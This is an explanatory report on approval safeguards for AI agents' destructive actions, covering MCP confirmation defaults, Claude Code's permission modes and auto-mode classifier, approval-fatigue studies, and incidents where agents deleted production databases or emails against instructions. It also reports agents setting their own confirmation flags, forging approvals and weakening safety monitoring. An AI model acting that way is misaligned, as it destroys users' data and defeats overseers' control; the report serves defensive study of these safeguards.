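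Docker's *MCP access policies* explains that when a rule requires approval, Docker's gateway between agents and MCP servers denies the call if the application can't relay the question, the user declines or an error occurs. However, the prompt doesn't include the tool's raw arguments, so the shop's developer might see a request to use `delete_database` without learning which database the agent has chosen.

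Developers may have good reasons for letting a server fail open. A server that refuses whenever it can't ask the user would be useless in many applications, and its developers may assume that the application has already asked. Yao and colleagues quote the developers of a server for the mapping program QGIS, who turned off its confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". That is true of some clients but not of many others.

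### Confirmation flags that the model can set

Some servers refuse a deletion unless the call includes an argument such as `confirm=true`. If it is missing, the server replies that the caller must set it. This may be intended to make the agent consult the user before trying again, but the model writes the arguments and can set the flag itself. A confirmation token has the same weakness if the server sends it to the model, which then only has to repeat it.

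In live deletion tests by Yao and colleagues, five of seven programs deleted a note without prompting the user. One model usually set the confirmation flag on its first call, before the server had requested it.

A flag can still be a useful reminder. If the first call returns a preview showing that `billing-test` received new entries this morning, the model may reconsider. This could lower p in the formula for expected loss, the chance that the agent proposes a harmful action. But it doesn't raise c, the share of harmful actions that reach a person, because no person sees the flag.

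### What tool servers do by default

Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry, taking the 200 most popular and 800 at random from the rest. They defined destructive tools broadly, including those that can send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands as well as those that can cause data loss. A program searched the code for such tools. Two language models then read a sample of the flagged tools and classified how each one asked for confirmation, and a third model settled disagreements. The models judged 269 of the 366 sampled tools destructive.

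| What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool as destructive but never asks | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but proceeds if it can't ask | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The first two rows together give the headline estimate that 90 per cent of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, with a 95 per cent interval of 82 to 95 per cent. The split between those rows is much less certain, and the share that does nothing could be anywhere from 43 to 88 per cent.

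The interval is wide partly because the search program missed most destructive tools. The researchers had the models list every tool in 40 of the repositories and found 319 destructive ones, of which the program had flagged only 54. The estimate corrects for this, but the correction depends on those 40 repositories. Leaving out any one of them changes the 90 per cent figure to between 87 and 91.

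Two people checked the models' classifications of 60 tools and agreed about the type of confirmation for 58. They disagreed with the models' labeling of five tools as destructive, because each performed an action that was reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

Few servers use elicitation. In 19 of the 1,000 repositories, Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that by default prompt the user before a destructive action. If the application can't relay the prompt, 30 of these tools proceed anyway, 100 accept a flag that the model can set, and 38 don't proceed. So about three quarters of these tools can proceed without a person's answer.

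### What applications do by default

Yao and colleagues also examined 41 open-source programs that can connect to MCP servers. Of these, 25 are applications and 16 are development kits, which are libraries for building agents. An AI agent read each program's source code to trace what happens to an ordinary MCP tool call in a fresh installation. A second agent from another company repeated this for 20 of the programs and reached the same result every time.

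Seven programs, including VS Code and Google's Gemini CLI, prompt the user before ordinary MCP calls. OpenAI's Codex CLI decides based on the tool's labels, and Qwen Code has a language model decide. The other 32 have no approval step by default. These are all 16 development kits and 16 of the 25 applications, including Cline, LibreChat and n8n.

The kits leave approval to whoever builds the agent. Twelve of them have an approval option or a place to insert a check before each call, but a developer who copies the minimal example gets neither. Four kits have neither feature.

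The standard advises server developers to label tools such as `delete_database` as destructive, but the label changed nothing in 39 of the 41 programs. Those that prompt the user do so with or without the label, and the rest ignore it.

Majeed and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger collection of 1,723 MCP applications on GitHub. Only 37.2 per cent had code that holds a tool call until a person approves it, while 90.8 per cent logged at least part of what happened. Logs help to explain a deletion afterwards but don't prevent it. Majeed and colleagues counted applications that contain an approval step, whereas Yao and colleagues checked whether one is active by default.

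### Combining the two sides

Either the tool server or the agent application can ask the user to approve a destructive call. Yao and colleagues therefore paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each application and checked whether the default settings enforced human approval. The default settings did not enforce it in 60.7 per cent of pairs with the 25 applications, or in 74.9 per cent of pairs with all 41 programs.

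The application determines most of this result. Since 16 of the 25 applications have no approval step, 64 per cent of the pairs depend on the server for any check. Even after counting the servers' own questions and refusals, 60.7 per cent of all pairs have no check from either the application or the server.

The figure therefore depends heavily on which applications are included. The researchers also looked at seven closed-source products, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, using their documentation. Adding these lowers the figure to 47.5 per cent, which implies that hardly any pairs with the seven lacked approval. Every application counts equally, regardless of how many users it has, so neither percentage is an estimate of how many real tool calls run without approval. Settings can also change after installation, because an operator can switch approval on and a user can switch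 it off by choosing "always allow".

A company can't use these figures as an estimate of c either, because its staff use particular applications, not an average of 25. For calls to its MCP servers, c may be close to 0 in one application and close to 1 in another. The company can test each application its staff use by asking the agent to delete a scratch database and seeing whether a prompt appears.

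### What the proposed fixes would cost

Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen to the pairs if everyone changed one default. The last column gives the share of pairs in which someone would have to answer a prompt for a tool that the search program had flagged but the models judged not destructive.

| Default | No enforced approval | Server refuses | User asked about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
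| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every application prompts unless a tool's labels mark it as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses if it can't ask | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying every question would help little because so few servers ask one.

Prompting for every tool that isn't labelled read-only or non-destructive would help most. The remaining 5.4 per cent are destructive tools with the wrong label. This figure covers only tools that the search program flagged, and allowing for those it missed, at least 10.6 per cent of pairs across all 41 programs would still lack approval. An application could catch more of them by skipping the prompt only for read-only tools, but it would also interrupt people for harmless additions.

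The drawback is that prompts for harmless tools would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 per cent of pairs. Those figures leave out most tools that only read data, because the search program didn't flag them, and many of these would cause prompts too. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) started servers chosen at random from the registry and found that 58.8 per cent of their 2,766 tools had no safety labels. On each server, either all of the tools had labels or none did. With an unlabelled server, the shop's developer would have to approve even a request to list the databases, and might pay less attention by the time the deletion came up.

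Server developers could avoid many of these prompts by labelling their read-only tools, which takes one line per tool. But applications should rely on these labels only when they come from trusted servers.

If every destructive tool refused to run whenever it couldn't ask the user, no pair would run without approval, but 71.0 per cent would end in a refusal. That might be acceptable for deleting a production database, but as a general rule it would encourage people to switch the safeguard off. In 14.4 per cent of pairs across all 41 programs, the server would needlessly refuse a call that the user had already approved in the application, because it couldn't see that approval.

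Yao and colleagues suggest addressing this by changing MCP so that an application can declare that it obtains human approval. A server could then refuse only when nobody had been asked. However, the server would have no way to verify the declaration, which would be misleading if the user had chosen "always allow".

If an agent only needs to read from a system, the operator can remove the dangerous tools instead. The server for Kubernetes has a `read_only` setting that gives the agent only read tools, and another setting that disables tools labelled as destructive. Neither setting prompts the user, and both rely on the server's labels for its own tools, so the operator doesn't have to trust labels from an unknown third party. They cover only actions that go through that server, so an agent with its own command-line access could still run `kubectl delete`.

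### Approval through a separate channel

Even a server that fails closed may accept an answer that no person gave. The application returns the user's reply, so a program acting as the application can supply the reply itself. Docker warns that an autonomous client can do this with prompts from Docker's gateway, and recommends banning outright any operation that must never run.

The alternative is to collect the approval somewhere the agent can't access, such as an app on the user's phone. In *Context Kubernetes*, Mouzouni (2026) sets three conditions for approving the riskiest actions. The approval channel must be outside the environment where the agent runs, the agent must not be able to read from or write to it, and the person must identify themselves with a separate factor, such as a one-time code or a fingerprint. Context Kubernetes controls which company documents agents can see and which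 actions they can take. It borrows its design from Kubernetes but doesn't manage clusters.

Approving every action by phone would be tiresome, so Mouzouni divides actions into tiers. The agent can read documents and write drafts freely. It can send an internal message after the user confirms in the agent's own window. Signing a contract requires approval through the separate channel, and the agent may never take some actions, such as dismissing an employee. For the shop, restarting a test database might need an ordinary prompt, while deleting one might need approval by phone.

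Mouzouni checked the public documentation of four business platforms, from Microsoft, Salesforce, Amazon and Google, against the three conditions. All four let a person approve actions, but none met all three conditions. The standard is strict in places. For example, Microsoft's Copilot Studio can email a person a request, but it fails the second condition because the reply returns to the workflow as data the agent can read, which is much less dangerous than the agent being able to forge an approval.

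Mouzouni also built a prototype and ran eight tests of the separate channel, and the prototype passed them all. The one-time code never appeared in any response the agent could see. The prototype rejected 100 wrong codes, expired codes and used codes, and the agent couldn't get a high-risk action approved through the ordinary prompt. But the channel was simulated, so the tests support the logic of the design but don't show that a real phone or authentication service would be secure.

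Another experiment tested five risky actions under three sets of permissions. With no restrictions on the agent, all five went ahead. Ordinary role-based permissions stopped four, and Mouzouni's tiers stopped all five or held them for approval. The role-based system let through an email containing confidential prices because the user's role allowed sending email. The tiers held that email for approval, but the prototype held every email the agent tried to send, without checking whether it contained prices. As Mouzouni acknowledges, these outcomes follow from how each system was configured, so they show what the tiers can be configured to do, not how often they would stop a real accident.

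Another advantage of a separate channel is that the server can contact the user directly, without the application relaying anything. In the pairs that Yao and colleagues examined, servers with such a channel could ask the user regardless of which application was connected, but they accounted for only 0.9 per cent of pairs with the 25 applications.

MCP's URL mode lets a server ask for a user's approval on a web page. The server asks the application to send the user there, and what the user enters doesn't pass through the application. The application reports only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server has to check whether the user then approved the action. The project *kubernetes mcp guard* handles Kubernetes changes similarly. The agent's application receives a link to an approval page, where the user must be logged in through a browser, and the project's software checks that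 the same person made the request.

A web page is separate from the agent only if the agent can't operate the browser. An agent that controls the user's logged-in browser might be able to open the page and press the button, so Mouzouni recommends an authentication app on a personal device.

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane proposed confirmation by text message or email, which would also be a separate channel as long as the agent couldn't read or answer those messages.

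## Claude Code: when people approve almost everything

An approval prompt prevents damage only if the person refuses harmful actions. The best data on this come from Claude Code, whose users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. It therefore built a mode in which a second language model makes most decisions. In Anthropic's own test, that model caught far more dangerous commands than people did. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

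### The permission modes in late 2026

A permission mode determines what Claude Code may do without asking. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists six:

| Mode | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before most file edits, shell commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Edits, moves and deletes files in the working folder without asking, but asks about most other actions |
| Plan | Explores and writes a plan, then waits for approval before editing |
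| Auto | Has a second model review most actions and block risky ones |
| Don't ask | Refuses anything that would need a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Runs almost everything without asking |

New sessions in the terminal and in VS Code now start in auto mode unless someone has chosen a different mode. Programs that run Claude Code without a user start in manual mode, and any call that needs approval fails unless the developer has provided a way to approve it.

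A user's rule that denies an action works in every mode, and a rule that requires asking forces a prompt even in auto mode. The fictional shop could use auto mode and still require a person's approval for `kubectl delete`. Even in bypass mode, Claude Code asks before a few deletions, such as `rm -rf ~`, which would erase the user's home folder. In the terminal, it refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes.

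Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks if the user's request clearly depends on it. A developer who wants questions about `billing-test` should therefore ask for them in the request.

### Why the approval rate says little about caution

Suppose people see 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and approve 930. The 70 they refuse could include all 10 harmful requests or none. So in the formula for expected loss, d (the share of harmful actions that people refuse once they see them) could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

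The approval rate does set an upper limit on d:

d ≤ (1 − a) / h

Here a is the share of requests that people approve and h is the share that are harmful. In the example, the right side is 0.07 / 0.01 = 7, which sets no limit because d cannot exceed 1. If 20 per cent of the requests were harmful, d could be at most 0.35. The approval rate therefore limits d only if harmful requests outnumber refusals.

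Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a higher approval rate of 97 per cent, but also that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve single commands by reflex. That is plausible, but the rates could also differ because most shell commands are routine and deserve approval, while people may reject a plan because they want a different design.

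The approval rate also leaves out commands that nobody saw. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. These choices reduce c, the share of harmful actions that reach a person.

### How experienced developers supervise agents

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they use full automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users interrupted it in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between the user's message and the point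 where it stops.

Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. Watching can work for code, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and interrupting the agent afterwards would not have restored the volume. Users' reasons for interrupting also had little to do with danger. They most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). These data are from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was the default.

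*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Checking code and checking actions seem to be separate habits, which matters for infrastructure because a deletion may never appear in the code.

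Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Seventy per cent of them often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action.

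The survey relies on people's own accounts, and its sample doesn't represent developers in general. It also can't show how many of the approved actions were harmful. But the pattern fits older research, noted by Wu and colleagues, which found that people pay less attention to security warnings they see repeatedly.

### How auto mode decides

When the agent proposes an action in auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules. It then allows read-only actions and most edits in the working folder. Almost everything else, including shell commands, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block the action.

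Anthropic originally described the classifier as working in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons step by step about each action the first one flags, and clears most of the harmless ones.

The classifier receives the user's messages and standing instructions, along with the commands the agent wants to run. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier commands, because these might contain an attacker's instructions. The shop's classifier would therefore have no record that `billing-test` received new entries this morning. To supply such facts, the company would have to write a hook.

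The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised the action. By default, it blocks `terraform destroy`, changes to the structure of production databases, and the deletion of a database that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. "Remove the old test databases" should therefore not be enough for the agent to delete the namespace `test`. But if the developer then writes "delete the database `billing-test`", they have named both the action and the target, so the classifier may well allow the deletion, even though the developer has never heard about the invoices.

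A user can also set limits in the conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier will block actions that break them. A check like this, separate from the agent, would have helped enforce Lemkin's code freeze at SaaStr. However, Claude Code may drop the limit when it condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a guarantee.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand Kubernetes pods and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

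### Missed actions and needless blocks

Anthropic originally tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | What the figures measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

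The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets more harmful actions through. At these rates, in the earlier example of 1,000 requests with ten harmful ones, the first stage alone would block about nine harmful requests and 84 harmless ones. The full classifier would block about eight harmful requests and four harmless ones.

The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to accidents, but it is based on only about nine missed actions out of 52. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The sample consists of actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do worse on those.

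In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a forced upload that overwrites earlier work. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, ABC News reported. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the environment.

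Anthropic has since published lower miss rates, but they come from different tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Nobody has published a new result for the 52 real actions.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

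In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic also reported a direct comparison between people and auto mode. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

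Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused six that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

People caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier missed. If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and an inattentive person, the share stopped would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

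The testers also became less careful during a session. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The testers' 0.136 and auto mode's 0.89 can each serve as cd in the formula, the share of harmful actions stopped. With the invented values from the first example (harmful proposals in 2 per cent of tasks, a $100,000 loss, 80 per cent of it undone), the expected loss per task is $346 with these testers and $44 with auto mode.

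The real difference may be smaller. The testers were not working on their own systems and had little to lose from a wrong answer, so a developer might check a command aimed at the company's production database more carefully. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous. The commands in the July 2026 Prisma accident and at PocketOS were less obvious, because the damage depended on which database an address or a string of characters referred to. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side refused in this test, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 per cent.

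Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode involved serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who choose auto mode may do different work, a model graded the harm, and the figures are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions.

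### Do fewer prompts get more attention?

The argument for auto mode is that a classifier doesn't get tired, and that people may read the few remaining prompts more carefully. The argument against it is that a model's mistakes replace a person's. When the classifier wrongly allows a deletion, no prompt appears, so even an alert developer can't stop it. Customers also all rely on much the same classifier, so the same errors can affect all of them. Anthropic concedes that for people who carefully review every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

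*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three kinds of approval. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet.

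| Approval design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model allows safe actions and refers the rest to a person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people refuse more of the unrequested actions. The model referred all seven of these actions to a person, so people who saw 10 prompts had as many chances to refuse them as people who saw 18. But 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, and developers can see hundreds, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit for someone who goes from 200 prompts a day to five.

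The rules performed worst because people rarely used them to decide anything. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as deletion, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. For example, they approved deleting the timesheet in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent among people who had to approve every action. This gap may be partly because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and did not see the prompt. But the rules also blocked less overall, so that can't fully explain it.

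A rule that blocks deletions in production would be safer for the shop than one that requires approval for each one. Yan's results suggest that people prefer to keep their options open, so an administrator may have to set the blocking rule for them.

### Reviewing a plan before the work starts

Another way to reduce approval prompts is to have a person approve the whole plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant based on GPT-3.5, a much older model than those in use now. The assistant worked on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Three of its plans were correct and three had flaws.

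Among participants who saw the plan but could not edit it, only 3 to 21 per cent said they did not trust a flawed plan to work, depending on the plan. In one task, the assistant had to make two currency transactions, but the plan put both in a single step and the assistant then carried out only one. The plan mentioned everything the user had asked for, so the flaw was easy to miss.

Letting people edit the plans slightly improved the currency plan but made all three plans that were already correct worse on average. Supervising the steps helped when there was an obvious mistake to fix. On a travel task where the assistant tended to pick the wrong itinerary, the success rate rose from about 5 to 22 per cent. Across all tasks, 56 per cent of results were correct when people took part in both planning and execution, compared with 54 per cent when they took part in neither. He and colleagues paid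 the people who did both for an extra ten minutes, on top of an estimated 30.

These results are a reason for caution about the 39 per cent of plans that Claude Code's users reject. The rejections suggest that people engage with plans, but someone who objects to a plan's design may still overlook a step that would delete the wrong database.

### What a useful prompt shows

People can't judge an action if the prompt leaves out its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports and links 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, users had switched to automatic approval, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

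Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, the paper that introduced UnderSpecBench, identify three things a permission decision depends on: the action, the exact object and the environment. Interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) add that users want to know whether they can undo an action and whether they can find out later what happened. For the request to delete the shop's `test` namespace, a better prompt might look like this:

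| | Ordinary prompt | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Namespace `test` | Databases `search-test`, `catalog-test` and `billing-test` |
| Environment | Not shown | Main cluster, where the finance team's invoice program uses `billing-test` |
| Effect | Delete | Erases all three databases and their disks, including entries made today |
| Reversibility | Not shown | No backup of `billing-test` outside the namespace |

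The developer no longer needs to know about the invoices beforehand, because the prompt gives a reason to stop and call finance.

Software should look up these facts itself instead of copying the agent's description. If the agent is wrong that all three databases are idle, its description will repeat the mistake. Claude Code already does this for code by checking for unsaved work before a command that could discard it and passing the result to the classifier. A similar check for databases could find the time of the last entry and look for backups, which would help both the classifier and the person.

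There is little direct evidence on how much a better prompt would help, because none of these experiments compared a bare command with a fuller description of the same action. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review, but this may be because careful people do both kinds of checking. Yan's prompts already described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and people who saw every action still approved 40 per cent of the unrequested ones.

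Detailed prompts would also cause fatigue if they appeared for every command, so it makes sense to reserve them for actions that software can't reliably undo. These may be rare. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the tool calls made through its public API were irreversible. At that rate, if the software can identify the irreversible calls, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would need about four detailed prompts a day.

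## Agent memory: two incidents and a Kubernetes experiment

Agents use memory to record what infrastructure exists, to remember a person's rules during a long task, and to avoid repeating past mistakes. The evidence that memory prevents damage is strongest for rules. In simulations, agents took fewer forbidden actions when software restored a lost rule to the conversation. The main evidence on infrastructure records is an accident in which a wrong record led an agent to delete a live database. A controlled experiment on Kubernetes found that memory of past mistakes helped with one kind of fault, but it didn't report damage separately.

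### DataTalks.Club: the wrong state file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses on data and machine learning. Its course platform ran on Amazon's cloud, AWS, and held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the platform's database and the infrastructure around it. Grigorev described the accident in a post, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, and later in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

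The task that night had nothing to do with the course platform. Grigorev was moving the website of a new project to AWS. Claude Code recommended a separate Terraform setup for it, but he added it to the one that managed the platform, so that both could share a private network. He estimates that this saved $5 to $10 a month. The deletion then came about in four steps:

1. Grigorev was using a new laptop. He thought Terraform's state file was in online storage, but it was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources, where he expected five or six. Claude Code was running without permission checks and had begun applying the plan before he could react. He stopped it partway, which left some duplicates of production resources.
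2. He told the agent to find the duplicates with the AWS command line, leave production alone and show him the list before deleting anything.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop as an archive and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder. This replaced the state file that listed the duplicates with one that listed production, and Grigorev didn't notice.
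4. Some duplicates were hard to delete one by one, so the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run.

Terraform had also created the production environment, so the command removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the cluster that ran the platform. Grigorev found out when the website stopped loading.

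Unlike at SaaStr or PocketOS, a person knew about this command before it ran. Grigorev agreed to it because he was wrong about which resources it would delete. His timeline describes the command as "auto-approve", so it skipped Terraform's usual confirmation, which would have listed the production database. Claude Code's auto mode might also have allowed the command, because Grigorev had agreed to it.

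### How the state file determines what Terraform destroys

Terraform uses a state file to identify the resources it manages. HashiCorp tried using cloud tags instead in early prototypes, but some resources and some cloud providers don't support them. In an example from HashiCorp's *Manage resources in Terraform state*, the state file's entry for a machine image contains its type (`aws_ami`), its name in the configuration (`ubuntu`) and the identifier AWS uses for it.

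Suppose the fictional shop's configuration describes a single database for orders, and the live database has the identifier `db-1`. The configuration is the same in every row of this table. The example assumes the cloud accepts a second database with the same settings.

| Situation | State file lists | `terraform apply` | `terraform destroy` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | `db-1` | Changes nothing | Deletes the live database |
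| New laptop without the state file | Nothing | Creates a duplicate, `db-2` | Deletes nothing |
| After that `apply` | `db-2` | Changes nothing | Deletes the empty duplicate |
| Old state file copied over the new one | `db-1` | Changes nothing | Deletes the live database and leaves the duplicate |

The last two rows have the same configuration and cloud, and differ only in a file on the laptop. That file determines whether the command deletes an empty database or the shop's orders. Grigorev thought the third row described his situation, but the fourth did.

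If a real object is missing from the state, the remedy is to add it before changing anything. HashiCorp describes a failed run that left an existing resource out of the state. The engineer imports the resource, which links it to the configuration again, and then runs `terraform plan` to check that Terraform no longer proposes any changes. Restoring Grigorev's old state file before the first `apply` could have served the same purpose.

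KubeIntellect's reuse of outdated metrics was a milder form of this problem. An agent that resumes from a checkpoint can also work from an outdated record, so an agent should look up the actual targets just before it deletes anything. In Grigorev's case, the agent had already used the AWS command line to separate the duplicates from production. But `terraform destroy` took its targets from the state file, so that separation no longer protected anything.

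### A 24-hour recovery and new safeguards

Grigorev expected to restore the snapshot AWS had taken at 2 a.m. The event log showed that the snapshot had existed, but he couldn't open it. In the interview, he explains that AWS deletes a managed database's backups along with the database. He writes in his post that, according to AWS support, the request had been to delete everything.

Around midnight he upgraded his support plan, which raised his AWS bill by about 10 per cent. Support replied within 40 minutes and found a snapshot he couldn't see. AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows, and the platform's homework data was intact. As at PocketOS, the data survived because the provider had a copy that the customer didn't know about.

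He then made several changes:

- He moved the state file to shared online storage, so that it no longer depends on one laptop.
- He switched on deletion protection for the database in both Terraform and AWS.
- He set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage, in storage that keeps earlier versions of deleted files.
- He automated a daily test that builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it.
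- He stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He reviews each plan and runs the commands himself.
- He gave the new website its own Terraform project.

Shared storage for the state file would have prevented the duplicates, so no cleanup would have been needed. But it wouldn't have made `terraform destroy` safe, because the shared state would still have covered production. Separate projects would have limited that command to the new website's resources. Deletion protection would have blocked the deletion of the database, although Grigorev points out that someone with command-line access can switch it off.

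The daily restore test checks whether backups can be restored, which the other measures depend on. Grigorev had relied on backups without testing a full recovery. A company that has never restored a backup has little basis for estimating r, the share of damage undone, in the expected-loss formula.

### OpenClaw: a lost instruction to wait

Three days before Grigorev's accident, another agent deleted email after its user had told it to wait. The suspected cause can affect any agent on a long task, including one that manages infrastructure.

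Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her inbox. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens a long conversation to make room for more. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote.

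Her screenshot shows the agent running deletion commands while she asks what it is doing and then tells it three times in two minutes to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it "attempted to delete" emails.

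Yue's explanation is plausible, but her posts don't include the shortened conversation needed to confirm it. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after her new messages. A stop control should therefore act on the harness, so that it works even if the model ignores the user or receives the message too late.

### What compaction does to rules

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. In compaction, the harness replaces the older messages with a summary. According to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, this typically starts when the window is 90 to 95 per cent full.

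In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested conversations of about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and found that they were on average 182 times as long as their summaries. A summary mainly has to let the agent continue its work. To do that, the agent needs to know that it is cleaning up an inbox, but it doesn't need to know that it has to wait for permission.

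Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's case with a simulated inbox of 460 emails and an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. They instructed the agent to suggest deletions but not act until told to. After compaction, a scripted user told it to continue but never approved a deletion.

| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
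| After compaction, with the rule stated again | 13 of 100 |

The summary left out the rule in 75 of the sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37 per cent). In the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule, the agent deleted emails in two (8 per cent). These figures are less precise than 100 independent sessions would give, because the sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases.

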